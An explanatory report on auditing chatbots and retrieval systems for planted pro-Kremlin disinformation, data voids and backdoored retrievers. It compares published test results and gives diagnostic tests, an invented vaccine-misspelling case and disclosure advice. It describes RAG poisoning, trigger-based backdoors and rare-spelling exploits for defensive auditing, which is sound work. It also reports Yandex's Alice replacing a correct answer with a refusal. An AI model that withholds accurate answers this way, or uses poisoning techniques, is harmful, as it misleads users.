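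The sources an answer cites don't show everything that influenced it. In *Experiment* (2025), Latvian journalists at Re:Baltica asked chatbots questions in Latvian. The answers cited no propaganda outlets directly, but they did cite Wikipedia articles into which somebody had inserted false statements.

Answers can also differ between languages because of what happens after retrieval. Euronews (2026) describes a study of Alice, the chatbot made by Yandex. Alice mostly refused questions or gave pro-Kremlin answers in Ukrainian, and mostly gave pro-Kremlin answers in Russian. Asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, it first answered correctly, then replaced the answer with a refusal. An auditor who compared only the final answers could mistake this censorship for a difference in sources.

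### A false story in smaller languages

The risk may be different in less widely spoken languages. Journalists at France 24 repeated a test first run by Nordic reporters, asking Microsoft's Copilot whether a Dane had died in an attack on a flight school in Kryvyi Rih, Ukraine. The story was false. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* reports that Copilot's answers in English and French identified it as false, but its answers in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian confirmed it.

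Chine Labbé of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, attributes such results to the supply of fact-checks. Labbé says chatbots now resist false stories better in widely spoken languages, and do much worse where propaganda is common and few people check it. That would also explain why Maristany de las Casas found little difference between five major languages.

The Copilot test is weak evidence by itself. It used one question, and the account doesn't give the number of times the journalists asked it in each language, so some of the difference may be chance. The account also doesn't list the pages Copilot retrieved. If it retrieved an English debunking for the English question and only the false story for the Danish one, that would explain the difference.

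### The Pravda network

Most of the debate about deliberate planting concerns the Pravda network. According to EUvsDisinfo, an EU project on Russian disinformation, France's agency against foreign digital interference, Viginum, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name "Portal Kombat". The network's 370 sites published about six million articles in 2025. They do no original reporting. According to eNCA's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn*, they republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, for readers in 49 countries.

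Few people seem to read them. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, found the sites so awkward to use that it suspected they were meant for software. It called the practice "LLM grooming", meaning the mass production of false stories to influence what large language models write.

The term covers two routes that an auditor should separate. False articles may enter a model's training data, or a search tool may retrieve them when somebody asks a question. A citation shows that the tool retrieved the article. If the model repeats a false claim with search turned off, the claim must come from training or the model must have made it up.

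Evidence for the training route is easy to overstate. An experiment by Anthropic and two British institutes used 250 documents to teach models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* cites this research as showing that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model of any size, but the experiment did not show that 250 articles can change a model's answers about the news.

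In most counts, chatbots rarely cite the network directly when they retrieve sources. Maristany de las Casas found two links to it in 300 answers, and the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited it for two of 30 questions. These counts understate the network's influence if other sites copy its articles.

The evidence of intent is better for a different operation. Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, summarises a Bloomberg report on leaked plans of the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions. The plans include imitations of Wikipedia, more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. The documents show what the company intended or promised to do, but not whether it worked, and companies paid to influence people have reason to exaggerate.

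### Deliberate seeding or thin coverage

Estimates of how often chatbots repeat false pro-Kremlin claims range from 5% to about 70%. The argument over the rate began in March 2025, when NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. In January 2026, it tested five such claims, and the chatbots repeated them as true in half the cases.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in a Harvard Kennedy School journal, found much less. The researchers put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, five copied very specific claims from Pravda sites, and three dealt with well-known claims that major media had debunked. Each chatbot answered every prompt four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 (5%)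 supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit organisation, based its questions on data voids, each involving a claim that Kremlin-aligned sites had promoted and mainstream media had barely covered. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%.

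A fourth test, by the British think tank Demos, falls in between. It used 50 claims from articles by one sanctioned Russian organisation. According to lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, 16.6% of the answers from five models used that organisation's material in a way that could spread propaganda, and 52% rejected the claim.

| Test | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | Ten narrow claims and three well-known ones | The answer supported the claim | 5% |
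| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | The answer could spread the claim | 16.6% |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network | The answer repeated the claim | 33% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Five claims from the Pravda network | The answer repeated the claim as true | About 50% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | The answer repeated the claim, even with a warning | 70–71% |

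#### How the questions change the result

Suppose a chatbot supports a false claim in 2% of its answers on well-covered topics and 40% of its answers on data voids. Its overall rate would be 5.8% in a test where a tenth of the questions concern data voids, and 32.4% in a test where four fifths do. These rates are invented, but the study by Alyukov and colleagues shows the same pattern with citations. All 34 citations of Pravda sites came from the 320 answers to the ten narrow prompts. The 96 answers about the three well-known claims contained none.

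GDI's figures are also higher because it counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer added a warning. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. Out of all 128 answers, that is about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral, which is closer to what Alyukov and colleagues measured.

Differences in questions and counting rules explain only part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their prompts from NewsGuard and got 160 answers to them. Even if all 21 answers in their study that supported a false claim had come from those prompts, the rate would have been 13%, well below NewsGuard's 33%. The two tests also covered different sets of chatbots, and Alyukov and colleagues used only some of NewsGuard's prompts.

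None of the tests used a sample of questions that ordinary people ask, so they can't be used to estimate the share of triggering searches that the reach formula needs. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* tries to fill this gap with surveys and Google Trends. It estimates that people in the EU see at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month. The estimate uses the 18% that Maristany de las Casas found, which is based partly on questions written to elicit pro-Russian sources. With the 11% for neutral questions, it falls to about 308,000. Both totals count every answer that cites a Russian state source, even if the answer rebuts that source.

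#### What each side replies

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain their results better than grooming does. If grooming had worked, they say, Pravda sites would appear for many kinds of prompt, but the sites appeared only where better sources were missing. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its coding rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting claims that chatbots had flagged as false. They also warn that exaggerating the threat can reduce trust in reliable media.

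NewsGuard's account conflicts with the last of those criticisms, since Labbé describes the 33% as cases in which chatbots repeated false stories as verified fact. Outsiders cannot tell which is right without the coding rules. Labbé's point about language is a stronger answer, because Alyukov and colleagues tested only in English, the language in which Labbé says chatbots resist false stories best.

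GDI rejects the choice between seeding and gaps as explanations, because hostile states can create the gaps themselves. One of its questions was whether Russia had taken control of a Ukrainian village called Volnoye. Mainstream media had not covered the event because, GDI says, it had not happened. An invented event always starts as a data void and remains one until somebody debunks it.

This weakens the main inference that Alyukov and colleagues draw. A search tool would also retrieve planted articles mostly where they have few competitors, so both explanations predict Pravda citations only on narrow topics. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, while Pravda translates almost everything. But translating everything into dozens of languages would also fill gaps without anyone choosing them, especially in languages with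 few reporters.

The NATO study fits neither explanation well. Pravda sites accounted for 1% of the hostile-state citations, which is evidence against that network being the cause. The assistants cited hostile-state sources most often on well-documented topics, such as history and minority rights, which is evidence against data voids. Russia's established media were simply a large part of what the assistants retrieved in Russian.

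GDI also tested whether known sites were responsible by blocking 191 of them from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers before the block and for one afterwards. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 against 13), though 34 pairs are too few to rule out an effect. Claude sometimes searched without giving citations, so GDI had to infer sources from the text of the answers.

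### Five ways a search term can lack good sources

In the 2019 edition of *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd distinguish five kinds.

- Breaking news: people suddenly search for a name or place that few had searched for before, and reliable reports do not yet exist.
- Strategic new terms: somebody coins a phrase, fills the results for it and then pushes it into public debate. "Crisis actor", a conspiracy theorists' name for supposedly fake victims of shootings, is their example.
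- Outdated terms: people keep searching for an expression that reliable writers have stopped using.
- Fragmented concepts: different groups use different words for the same thing and get separate sets of results.
- Problematic queries: the wording belongs to a hoax or a prejudice, so reliable pages rarely contain it.

A false story can fill a gap in breaking-news coverage in any language, including English. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it.

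Attackers have the most control over strategic new terms, such as the invented concept in the Fudan University experiment. They still have to get people to search for them.

### Spelling and script

An unusual spelling can create a void in the same way as an invented term, because word-counting search gives rare words a high weight. In a common version of BM25, a word that appears in $n$ of $N$ passages has the weight

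$$\text{IDF}=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$$

In a corpus of one million passages, a word found in 100,000 of them has a weight of 2.3, and a spelling found in ten has a weight of 11.5. A passage that contains the rare spelling therefore gains about five times as much from it as from the common word, while accurate passages that use the standard spelling gain nothing from it. Dense retrievers depend less on exact spelling, and search engines correct many misspellings, but either may fail to match two forms of an obscure name.

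Place names in Ukraine often have two English forms, one from Ukrainian and one from Russian. "Volnoye" comes from Russian, and the usual Ukrainian form is "Vilne". One of Mistral's eight answers about the village included the claim that the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group that tracks the front, did not mention Volnoye among recently captured settlements. A search for "Volnoye" could miss a report that used "Vilne", so the question's spelling may have favoured Russian state media. Asking the question again with "Vilne" would test this.

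The news audits described here translate questions or change their framing. None compares two spellings or two scripts within one language, so they cannot show whether someone who writes "Krivoy Rog" gets different sources from someone who writes "Kryvyi Rih". A test of this may exist elsewhere.

Serbian would suit a test of how a question's script affects the results, because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters and software can convert one to the other almost perfectly. An auditor could send each question in both scripts and change nothing else. The auditor would still need to interpret any differences in the results, since some Serbian news sites publish mainly in one script and an engine may prefer pages that match the script of the query.

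## Deciding what an audit has found and what to do about it

When two versions of a query return different results, an attacker may have tampered with the retriever or written passages to match the topic. But the topic may also lack good sources, the retriever may handle unusual wording poorly, or the results may have changed by chance. A fix for one cause may not work for another, so the auditor has to identify the cause before recommending a fix.

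### Five causes and the tests that separate them

| Cause | Pattern to expect | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance or personalisation | Two runs of the same query differ as much as the two versions do | Repeat each version in fresh sessions |
| Data void | Poor sources rank high for one topic, language or spelling | Ask the same kind of question on a well-covered topic, then add sound passages to a private copy of the corpus |
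| Passages written for the topic | The same few passages or claims recur across questions on the topic | Remove them and run the queries again |
| Ordinary weakness on unusual wording | The right passage drops out, and a different assortment replaces it each time | Measure the same drop on clean retrievers |
| Backdoored retriever | Queries with the feature return off-topic passages or lose the right ones, often on any topic | Swap in a clean copy of the same model |

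The tests are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Repeating a search takes minutes, while swapping the retriever requires embedding the corpus again. Outsiders can only repeat searches, change the topic and read the results, so they can rarely prove that a retriever has a backdoor.

How much variation to expect by chance depends on what the auditor measures. The sources in Google's AI Overviews change a lot from one date to another, but *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that whether an overview appeared at all was the same in 95.92% of 17,867 repeat comparisons. If 30 of 100 pairs of spellings produce an overview for only one spelling, chance is a poor explanation, because it would account for about four. The text of an answer is much less stable. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence of this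 to stating it as fact.

A retriever that nobody has tampered with can still rank results much worse when a query changes slightly. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, misspelled one word per query and measured how much the ranking score fell. On MS MARCO, it fell by 6–12% for three strong general-purpose models and by about 42% for Contriever. Replacing a word with a synonym lowered the score of every model they tested by 22–27%. A steep drop on misspelled queries is therefore weak evidence of tampering, especially in an older model.

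Grammar errors do less damage to a clean system than spelling errors do. When Jang and colleagues tested Contriever with the smaller language model, grammar errors lowered accuracy only from 37.6% to 35.6%, far less than spelling errors did. On SQuAD, accuracy fell from 27.6% to 17.6% with spelling errors and to 24.4% with grammar errors. A steep fall on grammar errors should therefore worry an auditor more than an equal fall on spelling errors.

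#### Two retriever swaps

Swapping the retriever only once can mislead an auditor. Garbled passages tuned to one retriever rarely rank high on another, so they usually drop out of the top results when the auditor switches to an unrelated model. The same would happen if the old model had a backdoor. To distinguish the two cases, the auditor can also test a fresh copy of the old model from its original publisher.

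| What is behind the suspect passages | Fresh copy of the same model | Unrelated clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the installed copy | They disappear | They disappear |
| Garbled text tuned to this model | They stay | They disappear |
| Fluent text on the topic | They stay | Most stay |

This fails if the publisher's copy has the backdoor. The auditor can check by writing harmless passages on unrelated topics with the suspected feature and adding them to a private copy of the corpus. If they rise in the rankings for unrelated queries that share the feature, the retriever is matching the feature itself. If the operator has trained the model further, there is no clean copy to download, so someone has to repeat the training on checked data.

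Clean models also differ from one another. For classifiers, *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) proposes measuring the suspect's median distance from a pool of clean models, which would suit retrievers too. If four clean retrievers lose between 10 and 20 points of accuracy on faulty queries, a suspect that loses 19 is within the normal range.

#### Tracing a wrong answer to its passages

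When a language model writes the answer, the auditor needs to know which passages caused the error. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a wrong answer a user has reported. The system ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and divides them into groups of k. The language model answers from one group at a time until enough groups have failed to produce the wrong answer, which narrows the search to a small part of the corpus. The system then scores each text in that part on its similarity to the question and its influence on the wrong answer, and uses clustering to separate the likely planted texts from the rest.

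Zhang and colleagues report high accuracy against 15 attacks on seven datasets, one of them with 16.7 million texts. They leave out attacks on the retriever, so their method can't find a backdoor that works by hiding good passages. Removing the identified texts once may not be enough, because other planted texts can move up into the top k. The system in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) repeats the search and removal until no planted text remains in the top k.

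### An invented case: a misspelled vaccine question

In this invented case, a health portal searches 400,000 passages, shows the top five and doesn't correct spelling. A contractor installed its retriever, which is supposed to be an unmodified public model. A parent reports that searching for "is the mesels vaccine safe for babies" returned a page recommending vitamin drops instead of the vaccine.

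The auditor asks the question ten times with each spelling, alternating between the two and starting a fresh session each time. The vitamin page appears all ten times for "mesels" and never for "measles", which rules out chance and personalisation.

The auditor then writes 80 vaccine questions, each in a correctly spelled version and a version with one misspelled name. Two people read the results without knowing which version produced them. The passages they flag all come from the vitamin website, which appears in the top five for 16 of the misspelled questions and none of the correctly spelled ones. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.00003. The misspellings also reduce the number of questions with a correct passage in the top five from 66 to 49.

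The auditor next tests 80 questions about asthma and diabetes, both correctly spelled and with similar misspellings. The right passage is in the top five for 68 of the correctly spelled questions and 55 of the misspelled ones, so misspelling hurts retrieval here too, but the vitamin website never appears. If a backdoor promoted the site for 20% of misspelled questions on any subject, the chance of seeing it in none of the 80 would be less than one in 50 million. A backdoor limited to vaccine questions is still possible.

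The remaining tests all use the 80 misspelled vaccine questions.

| Set-up | Vitamin website in top 5 | Right passage in top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Portal as installed | 16 | 49 |
| Fresh copy of the same model | 16 | 49 |
| Unrelated model | 13 | 57 |
| Website's 11 passages removed | 0 | 51 |
| 20 sound passages that mention the misspellings added | 5 | 62 |
| Spelling corrected before the search | 1 | 64 |

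A fresh copy of the retriever gives the same counts, so the auditor has no reason to suspect the installed copy. The website also ranks well with an unrelated model, so its text isn't tuned to one retriever. Most of the 17 correct passages that went missing were lost to the retriever's ordinary weakness, since removing the website brings back only two of them.

The vitamin website appears in results for the misspelled names because the corpus contains 9,200 passages with the correct names but only 14 with any of the misspellings, 11 of them from that website. Adding reliable passages with the misspellings pushes the website out of most results, as one would expect in a data void.

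The passages were probably planted deliberately, though the void may have arisen by accident. All 11 entered the corpus within two days, nine share a paragraph, and the misspellings occur only in the titles. This evidence doesn't identify the author.

The auditor concludes that someone probably wrote the passages to match misspelled vaccine questions, and that the passages ranked high because no reliable page used those spellings. The auditor found no sign of a backdoor in the tests.

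Now that the 11 passages are known, a program can count how often they appear without anyone reading the results. The auditor replays a month's 40,000 vaccine searches on a private copy of the system. The passages appear in 229 of the 1,200 misspelled searches and 22 of the other 38,800, for a reach of 251 searches. The operator removes the passages the same day, which ends that exposure, and then adds spelling correction to recover most of the correct answers that were missing.

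### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it addresses | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on checked data or replacing the retriever | Backdoors, and text tuned to the old model | Embedding the whole corpus again | Fluent passages on the topic still rank |
| Removing passages | Planted text | Staff time to confirm each one | The author can post more |
| Correcting queries before the search | Triggers in the wording, ordinary weakness | An extra step in every search | Can change the meaning, and leaves a backdoor in place |
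| Excluding listed sites | Known networks | Keeping the list current | Other sites carry the same claims |
| Warning banners | Data voids | Some loss of trust in good sources | People still see the pages |
| Publishing reliable material | Data voids | Writers who know the language and its usual spellings | Slow |

If chance explains the difference, the system needs no repair.

#### Replacing a retriever

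A new retriever can't use the old one's embeddings, so the operator has to embed every passage again. Whether the cost is prohibitive, as *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) says, depends on scale. The paper gives OpenAI's prices as $0.02 or $0.13 per million tokens, depending on the model. At those prices, embedding the 21 million Wikipedia passages in the grammar-error experiment, roughly 2.8 billion tokens, would cost about $56 or $364. A billion passages of that length would cost about $2,700 or $17,000 and take several days.

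The operator also has to store two sets of embeddings until the new one is ready. In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 27 pairs of old and new models to test ways to keep using the old set. They found that an operator who wants to retire the old set must still embed the whole corpus with the new model, so the methods only change when that happens. In the most useful one, the old model picks perhaps 50 candidates for each query and the new model re-ranks them, embedding passages as they come up. On one pair of models, this came within 0.0023 of the new model's recall (the share of relevant passages it finds) after embedding 26.4% of the corpus.

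Zhao and colleagues were considering ordinary upgrades. This shortcut is risky if the old model has a backdoor, because the old model still chooses the candidates. If the backdoor pushes the right passage out of the top 50, the new model would never receive it. Using BM25 until the new embeddings are ready avoids the suspect model, but the results will often be worse.

Before installing the replacement, the operator should find out who trained it and on what data. Xu and colleagues show that a downloaded retriever can misbehave even when the corpus is clean, and passing a backdoor detector does not prove that it is safe.

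#### Excluding sites and filling gaps

Exclusion lists are effective at blocking the sites on them but do little to stop the claims. In GDI's test on Claude, blocking known sites hardly changed how many answers agreed with the false claims. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports a similar result from NewsGuard, where Sadeghi is an editor. In May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing the Pravda network but repeated the same stories from other unreliable sites. The network also keeps adding domains. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells data for tracking such sites and debunking their claims, but GDI's test supports the same conclusion.

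Publishing reliable material on a poorly covered subject gives a search system something better to return, whoever is behind the poor sources. Sadeghi gives some idea of where this is needed, reporting that chatbots did well on the Bucha massacre, which media in many languages had covered, and badly on invented stories about Ukrainian officials' luxury purchases. Tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group found chatbots especially prone to citing the Pravda network in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. New pages have to use the words and spellings people type, or they will miss the queries they are meant for.

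### How consistently Google warned about data voids

A search engine can also warn people when the results are poor. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, studied how often Google did this. They collected 1.4 million different queries from social media posts that linked to a page of search results. They ran each query on Google from one location in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, and recorded the first page of results.

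About 1% of the queries produced a banner, but nearly all of these banners only warned that the results might not match the search. The banner about unreliable information appeared for 0.021% of queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third. Google apparently dropped it around August 2024. The average site quality of the results hardly improved, from 0.782 in the first round to 0.792 in the third on a scale from 0 to 1.

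Even while Google was using the banner, it did not show it consistently for the same queries. Of the 301 queries that had a banner in October 2023, 154 had lost it by March 2024. In June 2024, the researchers reran all 301 queries 73 times, about once every four hours. The banner always appeared for 40 queries, sometimes for 90 and never for 166. The other five returned no results. On average, 3.2% of the queries with a banner had lost it by the next run. For 25 of the 90 queries that sometimes had the banner, its appearance depended on whether one particular page was in the results.

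Robertson and colleagues trained a model on the pages that had banners and used it to look for other data voids. It found 29 to 58 times as many as Google had marked. A simpler rule, which counted a results page as poor if its sites' average quality score was 0.5 or less, found about 40 times as many as Google in the first round. That comparison is rough because only 17.9% of the pages with banners were poor by that rule, so Google and the researchers were partly flagging different things.

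The queries were mostly in English, and people had posted them to get others to search, so the percentages don't describe ordinary searches. Still, an auditor should not take a missing banner as a sign that the results are sound. Banners may also do slight harm, as Robertson and colleagues cite evidence that warnings about sources of unknown reputation slightly reduce trust in accurate ones.

### Google's spam policy and why it is hard to enforce

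In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on a personal website claiming that he was a champion hot-dog eater. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, the BBC found that content like this could influence answers from Google's AI Overviews and other chatbots. On 15 May, Google changed its documentation to say that its spam policies cover AI answers in Search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) points out that the change added no new rules, and Google says it was already enforcing the policies.

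Google's spam policy now prohibits "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Automated systems and human reviewers look for violations, and an offending site may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policy applies only to Google Search, so it doesn't protect people who use another company's chatbot or a hospital's own search tool.

An audit may not be able to establish intent, because a company that asks customers to review its product and one that pays for fake recommendations may leave similar text. Search Engine Journal reported in June 2026 that Google had not explained how it distinguishes between such practices. A planted comment can also sit on a page that AI tools would read anyway, and demoting the whole site would punish a forum for one user's comment. The defences in the Cornell Tech study all had drawbacks. A business that loses out may never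 know, because no tool shows site owners when an AI answer omits their site.

Large-scale copying is easier to prove because a reviewer doesn't have to judge whether any story is true. Google's policy also bans producing many pages by scraping and automatically translating other people's material when this adds little value. The Pravda network seems to fit that description.

*Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google released four spam updates in 2026 by early October. It also describes a test by Ray, a search consultant, on 100 queries about business software. When Google's AI answers cited a page on which a company ranked itself first, they left that company out of their recommendations 83% of the time. This might reflect enforcement or just a language model that discounts self-promotion, and search consultants have a commercial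 interest in such findings. *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that on 26 October Google extended its advice on user-posted spam to tools that let people publish shared pages, generated content or web apps.

Google's spam policy and terms of service also affect auditors, because both prohibit automated queries sent without Google's express permission. Many published audits of its search engine have used automated queries. An outside auditor should ask for permission or take legal advice before sending thousands of paired queries, and a smaller set typed by hand may be safer.

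### Whom to tell and what to withhold

The report should go first to whoever can fix the problem. For a planted passage, that is the operator of the search system and the site that hosts the text, such as a forum's moderators. If the retriever has a backdoor, its supplier and the site that distributes the model should also be told, because other operators may have installed the same model. Anyone can report a page to Google through its search quality user report, but Google mainly uses these reports to improve its automated systems, so one report may have no visible effect.

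Public reporting has sometimes led Google to change its results. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, recounts that researchers criticised Google in 2015 for the prominence of chemtrail conspiracy theories, and Google then demoted those results. In January 2026, Google removed AI Overviews from some medical searches after the Guardian reported misleading answers, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026). Google told the newspaper that it doesn't comment on individual removals, so auditors have to check for themselves whether a problem has been fixed. They should rerun the variants as well as the original query, because a fix may cover only the reported wording.

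So that the operator can reproduce the finding, the first report should contain the exact queries, the dates and locations of the searches, the ranked lists, and saved copies of the passages in case their author deletes them. It should also state how many searches returned nothing suspicious and which causes the auditor could not rule out.

A public report should leave out some of these details until the operator has fixed the problem. The exact query matters most, because anyone who reads it can search for it. Robertson and colleagues built their dataset from posts that sent people to particular searches, some of which led to data voids full of unreliable pages. The report should also omit links to the planted pages, their wording and the settings of any filter they evaded. If the cause is a data void, publishing the term before reliable pages exist helps attackers find a search where they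 will face no competition.

The auditor can still publish the kind of feature involved, the number of pairs, the success rate for each version, the test used to reach the verdict and whether a fix is in place. In the vaccine case, the auditor could write that misspelled disease names led to a commercial site in 16 of 80 searches, without listing the misspellings.

Withholding queries makes a finding harder to check, which was one of the complaints about NewsGuard's tests. The auditor can show the full set to an independent reviewer in confidence. The auditor can also publish a checksum of the query file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Once the operator has removed the passages and the void contains reliable pages, the auditor can release the queries, and readers can use the checksum to confirm that they are the ones the audit used.
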